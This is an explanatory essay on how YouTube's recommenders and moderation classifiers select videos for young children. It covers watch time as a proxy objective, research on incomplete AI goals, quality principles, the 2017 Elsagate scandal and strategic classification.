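# What failures of automated video selection for children show about specifying AI behavior

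## How software selects and screens videos for children

YouTube is Google's video-sharing site. Anyone may publish a video there, and software chooses most of what viewers see, with little help from editors. Many very young children watch it. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,054 American parents in May 2025 for *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*. Of those with a child under two, 62% said the child watched YouTube, up from 45% in 2020, and 35% said the child watched it daily. For children aged two to four, the shares were 84% and 51%.

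Two kinds of program do most of the selecting and screening. A recommender picks the videos a user sees next and puts them in order. A moderation classifier sorts uploads into allowed and not allowed, or suitable and unsuitable. Engineers train the classifier on examples that people have already judged, until its output mostly matches their judgments. The only criteria either program has for a good video for a three-year-old are the ones its makers put in.

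A system's specification is everything its makers put into it: its training goal, rules, labels and defaults. Defaults count because one that few parents change shapes what children see as surely as a written rule does. The goal is the hard part to specify because no one can directly measure whether a video is worth a child's time. Makers instead use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as minutes watched, which the system maximizes in place of what they want. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with what the makers want, but in children's video the two have often diverged in public. Companies that now write rules for chatbots used by children face the same difficulty of stating what they want from a system that will act on what they state.

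### YouTube Kids and the main site

YouTube introduced YouTube Kids, a free app for phones and tablets, on February 23, 2015 (YouTube, 2015). The app had large icons, voice search for children who could not yet spell, a timer, and a switch to turn off search. YouTube told parents they could "rest a little easier" because the app held only videos appropriate for children.

Software, not an editor, selects the videos in YouTube Kids. YouTube describes the app as a filtered version of its main site with far fewer videos, though there are still millions. A parent picks one of three age settings (four and under, five to eight, or nine to twelve), and the software chooses the videos for that setting. YouTube warns parents that its staff cannot review every video and that no automated system is perfect.

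The alternative to a filter is an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved items. YouTube Kids offers one as an optional setting called "Approved content only", under which a child can watch only the videos, channels and collections that a parent has picked, and cannot search. YouTube (2018) announced ready-made collections from trusted partners, which reduce how much parents have to pick themselves, but NDTV reported at the time that automated selection remained the default.

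Turning off search is a partial restriction, and YouTube's explanation of it is unclear. On its help page, YouTube tells parents that with search off, a child can reach only channels that YouTube Kids has verified. It also says there that recommended videos appear whether search is on or off, and always come from the complete set of videos in the app. The "complete set" may be smaller when search is off, but a parent could not tell from the page.

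Most toddlers who watch YouTube use the main site, where these settings don't apply. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, surveyed the parents of 361 two-year-olds in a Midwestern state. They found that 48.5% of the children regularly watched main YouTube, 5.5% regularly watched YouTube Kids and 6.9% watched both. Many of the parents had not heard of YouTube Kids. More than half of the parents had studied beyond a four-year degree, so the sample does not represent the country, but the gap is wide enough to remain after a large correction.

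### One upload, from the form to the screen

Suppose someone uploads a three-minute cartoon song about colors.

The uploader first fills in a form with a title, a description and a thumbnail, which is the still image people see before they choose a video. YouTube also requires the uploader to say whether the video is made for kids. All of this is metadata, meaning information attached to a video rather than part of its picture or sound. The uploader may be careless, mistaken or lying, and can change the metadata later. YouTube's *Edit video settings* explains how to change the title or thumbnail of a video that is already up, so a song that passed screening under one title can have a different one a week later.

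Uploaders have a reason to mislead, since a title that attracts more children brings more views, and views can bring advertising money. An adversarial uploader shapes a video or its metadata so that the system misclassifies it. The app's rules forbid misleading thumbnails, titles stuffed with keywords and mash-ups of unrelated children's themes, and YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* warns against titles that trick children into expecting a lesson. Uploaders' answers about a video's audience have also been wrong in the past, and YouTube's software sometimes classifies the audience differently from the uploader, as PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, reported.

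According to *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (Papadamou, 2021), YouTube relied heavily on users to report bad videos on the main site and on employees to inspect the reports, but this process was too slow for the volume. YouTube added machine-learned moderation, found it insufficient by itself, and brought human moderators back.

A video bound for YouTube Kids must pass a second filter. YouTube explained in April 2026 that the software examines the thumbnail, the title and the video itself, and blocks the video if it finds a problem in any of them (PPC Land, 2026). Human reviewers check samples of the results, and engineers adjust the filter when they find mistakes. The uploader supplies everything the software examines. Even when no uploader tries to mislead it, the classifier can be wrong, as can the people whose judgments trained it.

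If the song passes screening, a recommender still has to find it. Large sites have too many videos to score each one for every viewer on every visit, so recommenders usually draw up a short list of candidates first. YouTube has said that the candidates in YouTube Kids come from all the videos in the app that fit the child's age setting, except those the parent has blocked. The parent supplies this information, and it can stop matching the child who is watching. A toddler using an older sister's profile, for example, gets videos from the sister's pool.

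How the software picks candidates to follow a video is less clear. The Week's *Does 'Elsagate' prove YouTube is too big to control?*, written during the 2017 scandal over disturbing cartoons, attributed the choice to shared keywords or similar audiences. If the software matches keywords, an uploader can get a video placed next to a famous nursery rhyme by copying its keywords. If it matches audiences, which are harder to fake, it treats every child's viewing as evidence of what other children should see.

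Ranking puts the candidates in an order that, on the main site, has depended heavily on how long the viewer is likely to watch. In the app, YouTube says it bases recommendations on what the child has watched and searched for, and a new profile gets none until it has some history. PPC Land reports that search ranking on the main site depends partly on how well a video's title, description and content match the query, so the uploader's wording can affect selection again at this stage. YouTube gives the app's home screen an extra round of human review but leaves search results and recommendations to an algorithm.

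When the song ends, autoplay starts the next video without any input from the child. Unless a parent has disabled autoplay or paused the watch history, that video presumably still enters the history, and the next ranking builds on it.

Blocking and reporting both depend on an adult seeing something wrong in a video. Blocking removes the video for one child, while reporting removes it for every child using the app if YouTube's reviewers agree.

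### What a good classifier still lets through

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 videos, 100 are bad. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 500 good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 500 | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of bad items that the classifier flags, here 90 in 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 90 in 590, or about 15%.

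That last figure is low, even though the classifier clears about 95% of good videos, because of the base rate. Good videos outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on good videos produces more false flags than correct ones. If bad videos were ten times rarer, the same classifier would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 505, for a precision under 2%. Accuracy is also a poor guide. The classifier in the table judges 94.9% of the videos correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would judge 99% correctly.

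If the company blocks every flagged video, it removes 500 good videos from the children's catalog. If it sends the flagged videos to human reviewers, the reviewers watch more than five good videos for each bad one. Engineers can set the classifier to flag more readily, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, or less readily, which has the opposite effect. The right setting depends on how much worse it is to show a child a bad video than to hide a good one. This value judgment belongs in the specification, whether or not anyone writes it down.

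The ten misses are hard to find because they are among 9,410 videos that passed, about one in 940. A reviewer who checks 100 passed videos at random has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding any of them. At the same rate, a catalog of a million videos would contain more than a thousand misses.

Real catalogs differ from the table in two important ways. First, adversarial uploaders who learn what gets past the classifier can make more of it, so recall measured on last year's videos may overstate this year's recall. Second, children do not see a random sample of the catalog. The recommender determines how many of them see a missed video, so even if bad videos are rare in the catalog, they can make up a much larger share of what children see.

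### Why children are a hard case

Recommenders learn from what viewers do, and adults correct them without thinking about it by skipping videos, searching for something else or closing the app. Small children do much less of this. Woods and colleagues note that two-year-olds are only beginning to follow a story on video and have trouble applying what they see to real life. A child that age cannot tell that a cartoon is a poor imitation or that a counting song doesn't teach counting, and cannot report the video.

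Parents could screen videos for their children. Pew Research Center's *How parents describe their kids' tech use* reports that 93% of parents whose two-to-four-year-old watches YouTube said they watch together. But the survey asked only whether they ever do, so the 93% can include parents who also leave their child alone with a tablet while they cook dinner.

Whether small children can stop watching depends partly on the video player. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington built a player called Coco's Videos and gave preschoolers three versions of it. One locked the child out after the planned playlist, one suggested another activity, and one kept playing new videos (University of Washington, 2018). In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation*, Hiniker reported that when the playlist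 simply ended, children regularly put the tablet away themselves and said what they would do next, although they knew they could watch more. When autoplay took over, they kept watching and more often needed a parent to step in.

Long sessions are partly a result of autoplay, so a system that treats session length as a sign of liking will credit the videos with some of autoplay's effect. Woods and colleagues found no relation between toddlers' scores on three self-control tasks and how much attention-grabbing content they watched, although they had expected children with weak self-control to be drawn to it. Many of the toddlers could not finish the tasks, so the question is still open.

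What children watch is poor evidence of what is good for them. Of the 1,032 videos that Woods and colleagues examined, 39% relied on attention-catching effects such as flashing animation or stray giggling, while 17% had strong educational content. Parents chose some of those videos, so the figures don't prove that the recommender is at fault. But they do suggest that a system trained on toddlers' viewing would learn to favor videos with attention-catching effects.

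Finally, the viewer on record may not be the child. Some toddlers in the study watched on a parent's account, and the researchers had to keep the parent's own viewing out of the data. On a shared account, the history mixes the child's videos with the parent's, and the stated age is an adult's. Other toddlers watched without an account. YouTube offers a code that stops children from watching signed out on a television, but a parent has to turn it on.

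Three questions are worth asking about any failure in this chain. What did the system measure in place of what its makers wanted? Who, if anyone, gained by fooling it? (Some of the worst results happened without anyone deceiving the system.) Which label did the system rely on, whether a title, an audience setting or the age on an account, and who supplied it?

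## Watch time as the goal of YouTube's recommendations

In its early years, YouTube designed search and suggested videos to produce views, which favored videos that attracted clicks. An uploader could attract clicks with a thumbnail showing something the video did not contain. In YouTube's 2021 account of the system, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who spent over a decade on the recommender, described someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match in 2011. The viewer keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counted in the video's favor, even though the viewer had not found the footage.

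In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time, the time viewers spend watching, and in October it announced the same change for search. In a post dated September 6, YouTube (2012) explained to video creators that the recommender would now favor videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including whatever the viewer watched afterward. Uploaders who had shortened their videos so that more people would finish them would gain nothing. YouTube took more watching as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and mentioned that more watching also meant more revenue for its partners.

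YouTube's views fell by 20% immediately after the change, according to Goodrow. He told Business Insider about phone calls from people whose views had collapsed, including one who had made a living from misleading videos and would now have to go back to work.

Watch time was a better proxy objective than clicks because an adult who opens a misleading video leaves within seconds, though a two-year-old often doesn't. Critics inside and outside YouTube had a broader complaint that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, Mark Bergen and Lucas Shaw reported in the Bloomberg article *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (2019). Some uploaders of children's cartoons learned to exploit this focus.

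### How the ranking model predicted minutes

Four years later, three Google engineers published the recommender's design in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). It uses two neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a great many numbers that training adjusts. The first narrows millions of videos to a short list of a few hundred candidates, and the second scores those candidates for ranking.

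The engineers wrote that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" (quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*), so they trained on what users did as a stand-in for satisfaction. The inputs included the user's watch and search history and, according to del Río's *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* (2016), the user's age and gender.

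The scoring network learned from impressions. An impression is a single showing of a video's thumbnail to a user, who either clicks or doesn't. The standard tool for such yes-or-no data is logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a click, or the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The engineers still counted each unclicked impression as 1, but they weighted each clicked impression by the time the user then spent watching.

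Take a group of N impressions that look alike to the network, of which users clicked k and watched for T minutes in total. The clicked impressions now carry a weight of T and the unclicked ones a weight of N − k. Training pushes the network's estimated probability toward the clicked share of the total weight, T / (T + N − k). Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so the odds come to

T / (N − k), or total minutes divided by unclicked impressions.

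The engineers wanted expected watch time per impression, which is total watch time divided by the number of impressions (T / N). The odds overstate this by a factor of N / (N − k), where k is the number of impressions that users clicked. If users click on 5% of impressions, the overstatement is about 5%, which hardly matters. At 20% it is 25%, but clicks on YouTube were rare. The paper explains this only briefly. In *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016*, the blogger bourneli (2020) called the trick the paper's most valuable part but complained that the paper did not make clear why it works.

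An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. YouTube shows videos A and B 100 times each. The last column adds ten times when B autoplays for a toddler who never leaves. It assumes that the system logs an autoplayed video as a clicked one.

| | Video A | Video B | B with ten autoplays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Clicked or autoplayed | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Minutes watched each time | 1 | 12 | 12 |
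| Total minutes | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Unclicked | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Score (odds) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.89 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.64 |

The watch-time score ranks video B above video A, even though A would lead by four to one in a ranking by clicks. If A has a misleading thumbnail and B is a good documentary, that is the result YouTube wanted in 2012.

In the last column B's score has tripled, although no new viewer has chosen it and nobody has judged it good. The approximation has also become worse, because "clicks" are no longer rare. If B only ran by autoplay, there would be no unclicked impressions to divide by, and the score would have no upper limit. YouTube may well log autoplay more carefully than this, but careful logging would not fix the main problem, which is that the prediction is right. If YouTube shows B to that toddler again, it probably will run for twelve minutes.

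A more capable network would therefore not help. Covington and his colleagues found that wider and deeper networks gave better results and that their method clearly beat plain click prediction. But they measured the second comparison in watch time, so it could not show whether watch time was the right thing to predict.

### A theorem about goals that leave things out

Watch time doesn't measure most of what a parent cares about, such as whether the child learns anything or gets to bed. Leaving these things out doesn't necessarily cause harm, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it certainly does.

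In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot, their word for any AI system, receives a goal that mentions only some of these attributes. It changes the world step by step until it can't score any higher on that goal. Because resources are limited, past some point more of one attribute means less of another.

The paper's example is a content recommender. The designer cares about ad revenue (which comes from clicks or watch time), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Because resources are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designer puts only the first two in the goal, since they are the easiest to measure. The figures below are made up to fit these rules, with zero as the lowest value for any attribute.

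| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Goal (first two) | True value (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The goal rises all the way. True value rises with it for a while and then drops below where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their stronger main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad (formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact). Under this assumption, any fixed, incomplete goal eventually drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can sink low enough. Without it, they can construct an incomplete goal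 and a path along which the robot maximizes the goal while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The assumption holds, for instance, when attributes contribute separately to utility and each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it requires.

The model only partly fits a toddler watching YouTube. Resources are limited, since an hour of a child's attention spent on one video is not available for another, or for sleep. But the claim that more of everything is better does not hold. Few parents want a fourth hour of video, however good, so pursuing watch time can do harm even when it doesn't crowd anything out. It also matters who the "human" in the model is. This can be a user, a designer or a company, and a company that sells advertising wants minutes for their own sake in a way that a parent doesn't.

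YouTube's case is also milder than the theorem's in other ways. The theorem assumes a goal that nobody ever changes and a robot that pursues it to the limit. YouTube has changed its goal several times, and its recommender can only choose among videos that exist, although uploaders make more of whatever it promotes. The harm from an afternoon of bad cartoons is also limited. The shape of the curve in the table still applies, however. The 2012 change brought real gains by making misleading videos less profitable, but those gains were no evidence that further optimization would bring more.

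Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when a partial goal is safe to use. The human has to keep revising it, each time picking the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the system must not sacrifice anything without some gain in return. Small steps then make things better, as long as the human revises the goal before the system has moved too far. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* therefore supports what YouTube did next, though not necessarily the speed. YouTube introduced quality principles for children's videos about nine years after it made watch time the goal. Another approach is to limit how hard the system optimizes, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with work of this kind. For a preschooler, the limit could be as simple as a playlist that ends, which worked in Hiniker's trial.

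### Ratings alongside minutes

YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that it had changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it also had an internal measure called "quality watch time", though people familiar with the plans said the company had not settled how the measure worked. YouTube also used such measures in deciding how to pay its staff.

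A second Google paper describes the ranker as it was by then. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) starts from the gap between what users do and what is useful to them. The network it describes makes several predictions about each candidate video. Some concern engagement, such as whether the user will click and how long they will watch. Others concern satisfaction, such as whether the user will like the video, dismiss it or rate it highly. The network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction has its own gate, which learns how much weight to give each expert. The experts can therefore be weighted differently for predicting likes than for predicting watch time.

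Zhao and colleagues also describe part of how YouTube finds candidates for the next video. One method matches topics, and another picks videos that people have often watched together with the current one, so both of the explanations that circulated in 2017 were partly right.

In a live test on YouTube, the version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07%, compared with a smaller, plainer network. A plain network as large as the eight-expert version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%, so size alone accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. Both measures rose in both cases, so YouTube could apparently still increase one without reducing the other, at least for the average user.

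The ranker combines its predictions into one score by multiplying them together, using weights that engineers set by hand. Suppose the score is predicted minutes times predicted stars, each raised to a power that serves as its weight. If both powers are 1, a video with a predicted 12 minutes and 2 stars ties with one at 6 minutes and 4 stars. If the power on stars is 2 instead, the second video wins by 96 to 48. How much a minute should count compared with a good rating is a value judgment, and engineers make it by setting these weights, which parents never see.

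People click on the top item partly because it is at the top, so their clicks can be a misleading sign of what they want. A ranker trained on the results of its own rankings therefore learns to favor items it already ranked highly. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by adding a small side network that learned the effect of position, so that the main network could ignore it when ranking. Autoplay is an extreme case of the same problem, since the top item plays without a click.

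### Who answers when the viewer is three

The surveys ask viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. Goodrow explained that YouTube counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. It keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google found that users of a large commercial recommender, which they don't name, answered about 2% of such surveys. Satisfied users answered more often, which inflated the average rating. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from people who seldom answer. If one kind of user answers 3% of surveys and another answers 1%, each answer from the second kind counts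 three times as much. In live tests, the correction reduced unsatisfying experiences.

Weighting watch time by survey ratings doesn't work for viewers who never answer, because they give no rating to multiply by. A three-year-old cannot read the question. Any star rating from the child's tablet comes from a parent who may have missed the video, or from the child tapping the screen. Usually no answer arrives, and a model trained on answers from people who can read predicts one. On a parent's account, it predicts the parent's answer. YouTube checks the model against held-back answers, but this would not catch the error, since toddlers are missing from those answers too.

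Even adults' satisfaction is an imperfect guide to what YouTube should recommend. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that fans of an extremist channel give it glowing reviews. YouTube acknowledged the problem in 2021, when Goodrow wrote that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but YouTube still wouldn't want to recommend it. For such subjects, YouTube has people rate videos against written guidelines, trains classifiers on those ratings, and uses the results to override the other signals.

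Goodrow offered some evidence that YouTube can favor quality without reducing watch time. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. However, most of these viewers could stop watching when they had had enough.

### Quality principles for children's videos

Toddlers, like flat-earthers, can enjoy videos that are low in quality. YouTube again responded by writing down what it wanted. According to its guide, it introduced quality principles for children's and family videos in 2021, which child development specialists helped to write. High-quality videos encourage things like kindness, curiosity, imaginative play and practical skills. The low-quality list includes heavy promotion of products, stories that make no sense, fake lessons, and familiar characters in strange or risky situations.

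YouTube says it raises high-quality "made for kids" videos in recommendations and uses the principles to decide what enters YouTube Kids. A video that violates them may get few ads or none, and a channel that focuses heavily on low-quality children's videos may lose its share of ad revenue. Google's *Our responsibility approach to protecting kids and families on YouTube* announced these financial penalties in 2021.

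This repair differs from a survey in that YouTube stopped trying to infer what is good for a child from what the child does and put a description of it into the specification. A classifier still has to recognize a confusing story or a fake lesson among millions of uploads, and that is now the difficult part. Uploaders also adapt to the description, sometimes with only small changes. In *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*, YouTube praises creators who replaced junk food with healthy food in their videos, which is an improvement but leaves the rest of the video as it was. The channel Ryan's World changed more, moving from toy reviews toward science experiments.

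YouTube also reports there that viewing of high-quality content in YouTube Kids rose by more than 45% after it began using the principles in recommendations. It doesn't give the starting share or say how much total viewing grew over the same period, and YouTube itself both defined high quality and measured the increase. But a 2025 outside analysis by Bonus and colleagues, cited by Woods and colleagues, found that only a third of the YouTube videos had any educational content, most of it shallow. Three-quarters of the children had watched at least one video with problematic content.

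### What children's searches return

Older children outgrow nursery rhymes, and much of what they look for isn't labeled "made for kids", so those principles do little for them. To test what these children find instead, Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues at the University of Michigan picked twelve search terms popular with school-aged children, including Minecraft, Roblox and MrBeast, for *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* (2024). In January 2022 they entered each term on a new laptop, logged out and with autoplay off. They played the first video, took a screenshot of the twelve recommendations that appeared at its end, and played one of the twelve at random, repeating this until they had twenty screenshots per term.

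That gave 2,880 thumbnails. Trained students coded each one for six features, which could be absent, mild or clear.

| Feature | Mild or clear | Clear only |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Visual loudness | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Lavish excess | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Creepy or bizarre images | 44.6% | 15.3% |
| Violence, peril or pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% |
| Gender stereotypes, including sexualized bodies | 18.2% | 4.8% |

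The gap between the columns is large, and the mild category includes content that is only implied, so the 9.7% is probably the better starting point for a reader worried about violence. The university's press summary, Mostafavi's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*, gives a different figure for violence, a little under a third, which matches the mild cases alone.

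The researchers had expected the recommendations to get worse over the twenty steps, but visual loudness rose only slightly, gender stereotypes fell, and nothing else changed significantly. Radesky and colleagues suggest that the levels may have started too high to rise much, and that a child who always picks the scariest picture might reach worse videos than a random number generator would select. The method also left out most of the data a watch-time recommender uses, since a logged-out laptop has no history with YouTube and the researchers did not vary how long they watched. They also did not compare the recommendations with an unranked sample of videos. Although the study is good evidence of what a child sees after such a search, it only weakly supports the claim that the ranking goal is the cause.

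Uploaders still have a reason to use loud thumbnails ten years after YouTube gave up on clicks as its goal. Expected watch time per impression is the chance of a click multiplied by the expected minutes watched afterward, so a thumbnail that doubles the clicks doubles the score if people stay as long as before. YouTube gives uploaders a tool for testing rival thumbnails, which it extended to titles in December 2025. The tool picks the winner by watch time per impression, PPC Land reports. The 2016 ranker predicted the same quantity.

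### What YouTube says now

YouTube no longer describes watch time as the goal. *Recommendations*, a public YouTube page from 2026, lists viewing behavior, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and satisfaction surveys among the signals. It adds that outside evaluators help YouTube understand how "an average viewer" might perceive a video, a phrase that presumably doesn't refer to a two-year-old.

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, went into more detail in an interview YouTube published on September 1, 2026. According to PPC Land, he said the objective is long-term value to the user, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel that it delivered. He said no single metric measures that well and "we don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," giving the example of a viewer who stays to the end waiting for a payoff that never comes. The interviewer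 was a YouTube employee and Beaupré offered no data, but his description agrees with the papers by Google's researchers and differs greatly from YouTube's position in 2012.

Whether viewers come back is a poor test for toddlers, who will come back to nearly anything. Beaupré also said that the weights depend on the device. A like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it is easy to give, while time spent may matter more on a television. A toddler in front of a television gives no likes and answers no surveys, so the system may have little information except time spent. The question of whether a company is to blame for designing around time spent reached juries in 2026.

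## Disguised cartoon videos on YouTube Kids in 2017

In 2017 parents and journalists drew attention to a large number of YouTube videos that looked like well-known children's cartoons but showed the characters in pain, terrified or dying. Some had got into YouTube Kids. The scandal became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from the Disney film *Frozen*, who appeared in many of the videos.

### How the videos came to light

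Channels had been making videos of this kind since at least 2014. Soon after YouTube Kids opened in 2015, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an American advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about unsuitable videos that children could find through the app's search, including some about wine. In June 2016 The Guardian wrote about Webs and Tiaras, a channel on which adults dressed as Spider-Man and Elsa acted out bizarre skits. The skits had no dialogue, so they could attract viewers in any country.

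BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (March 27, 2017) describes a fake Peppa Pig cartoon in which a dentist with a huge syringe pulls out Peppa's teeth while she cries. The journalist Laura June had caught her three-year-old watching it. The animation was crude, but the girl thought it was the real Peppa. The BBC found hundreds of similar videos. One channel, whose videos had titles such as "BLOODY ELSA", had more than 5 billion views and was among the hundred most watched in the world. YouTube replied that its staff reviewed flagged videos around the clock and removed unsuitable ones from the app within hours. Several channels the BBC had pointed out then disappeared, including the one with the dentist video.

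On November 4 The New York Times reported that such videos were getting past the filter in YouTube Kids. Fortune (2017) described one in which characters from the series *PAW Patrol* die violently. Parents had also seen popular characters urinate on one another in the app, according to Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate videos*. YouTube told the Times that it had removed less than 0.005% of the app's videos in the previous 30 days, but that figure includes only videos YouTube had caught. Two days before the Times report, YouTube (2017) had announced that the app had more than 11 million viewers a week.

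The writer and artist James Bridle spread the story much further with a long essay, *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017), published on November 6. Bridle reported that a search for "peppa pig dentist" still brought up a torture version on the first page, more than seven months after the BBC's article. Bridle thought the newspapers were wrong to treat this as a moderation problem, because the whole system of automated selection and advertising encouraged people to make such videos.

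### Four kinds of video under one name

The fake dentist cartoon is an example of deliberate disguise. In a real episode, Peppa goes to the dentist, who is kind to her. A child looking for that episode could easily end up with the fake, which had no warning for parents.

Other videos were parodies meant for teenagers and adults. Common Sense Media's guide for families, *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos*, attributes them to a genre known as YouTube Poop, whose makers cut up familiar shows to amuse one another. The guide suggests that they also want to mock children's entertainment and expose weaknesses in how YouTube selects videos. So a parodist may deceive the system without wanting a child to watch. Pranksters on the message board 4chan went further, splicing pornography into children's shows and getting the results past YouTube's checks, according to a Polygon article that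 The Week quotes.

Many of the keyword videos were merely strange. Their makers strung popular search terms together into long titles. One title starts with "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs" and also mentions learning colors, nursery rhymes and "Finger Family", a children's song. Bridle put the number of "Finger Family" videos on YouTube at 17 million or more. In the "Wrong Heads" video, the heads of characters from *Aladdin* land on the wrong bodies, and a little girl from another film cries until they match. Bridle found nothing inappropriate in it, only something "off". The title is weak evidence that software produced the video, though Bridle took it as proof, because another channel in the essay, Bounce Patrol Kids, had similar titles and used live actors.

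The main concern with Toy Freaks was the children on screen. Greg Chism filmed his two young daughters pretending to vomit, or screaming as he surprised them with frogs in the bath, according to The Independent's *YouTube bans man with eight million subscribers over disturbing videos*. Parents had complained about the channel repeatedly, The Outline reported. YouTube closed it in mid-November, citing its recently tightened enforcement on videos featuring minors in a statement quoted by Tubefilter (2017). Chism told What's Trending that his videos were "just family videos", and that viewers had flagged three that he hadn't known were in YouTube Kids. If he was right, the app's software had selected those three without any effort by him to get them in. Authorities in Missouri and Illinois investigated him but brought no criminal charges, according to Tubefilter's *After Investigation, Father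 Behind Terminated YouTube Channel Toy Freaks Won't Face Criminal Charges* (2017).

A perfect filter on YouTube Kids would have kept all four kinds of video away from the app's viewers, but it would not have helped Chism's daughters, who appeared in videos on a main-site channel with over 8.5 million subscribers.

### What the makers wanted

The makers rarely explained themselves. The BBC wrote to several, and none replied. The Times traced one channel of counterfeit cartoons, Super Zeus TV, to a business registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man there said a team of about 100 people produced the videos, then stopped answering. A member of the Webs and Tiaras team said it was a project among friends in Canada, with no larger company behind it.

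Advertising money is the most likely motive for the high-volume channels. In a passage of Bridle's essay that The Daily Dot republished, a friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video thought half a dozen people could run such a studio. The friend explained that character models and recorded movements were easy to get, and that children's video was one of the few places where cheap 3D animation could make money, because viewers' standards were low. Video length also seemed to matter, which is consistent with a recommender that favored watch time.

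Money explains why there were so many videos better than it explains why they were violent. Frightening scenes may have kept small children watching, and makers may have copied whatever did well without caring why. The Verge had observed in February that the skits were full of things that fascinate or scare young children, such as injections and going to the toilet. This explanation is plausible, but view counts can't confirm it because many of the views may have come from bots, as Bridle suspected.

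Laura June, quoted in Mamamia, believed that the makers deliberately put the videos in front of children "via confusing tags". Bridle doubted that most makers meant to upset anyone. Both could be right, because a maker can want children to watch without caring whether the videos upset them.

### Why the disguise worked

Parents judge whether a cartoon is safe by its characters, title and thumbnail, and YouTube's software had much the same evidence. According to klicksafe's *Disturbing YouTube videos with famous child heroes*, a German guide for parents, uploaders used tags such as "learn colors" and "fidget spinner" to suggest that a video was for children. Fortune (2026), looking back on the scandal, mentions the tags "education" and "fun". The Conversation explained that a child who searched for Peppa Pig got any video with that name in its title or tags, which led to more suggestions.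 Parents said the worst videos often turned up among the suggestions.

YouTube didn't publish how much weight its filter gave to each of these things, so any account of how the videos passed is partly inferred from the ones that did. But it's clear why the evidence had become unreliable. On television, Peppa Pig was a sign of safety because only companies with the rights could broadcast her, and they checked what they broadcast. Bridle pointed out that YouTube had separated the character from the company. Anyone could now draw Peppa, and a three-year-old would accept even a bad drawing of her.

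The same problem arises wherever people can see and change what a decision depends on. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might want to use it in choosing pupils. Parents who found out could then buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

The model is a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes a rule f that gives each possible input either +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The contestant starts with an input x, sees the rule, and may change x to y, which loses them c(x, y). Their payoff is f(y) − c(x, y). Going from −1 to +1 gains 2, so a contestant whose x would be rejected changes it if c(x, y) is less than 2 for some accepted y. The jury succeeds when its verdict on y is the correct verdict on x. It therefore needs a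 rule that works on the inputs people submit once they know the rule, which may be quite different from the inputs it learned from.

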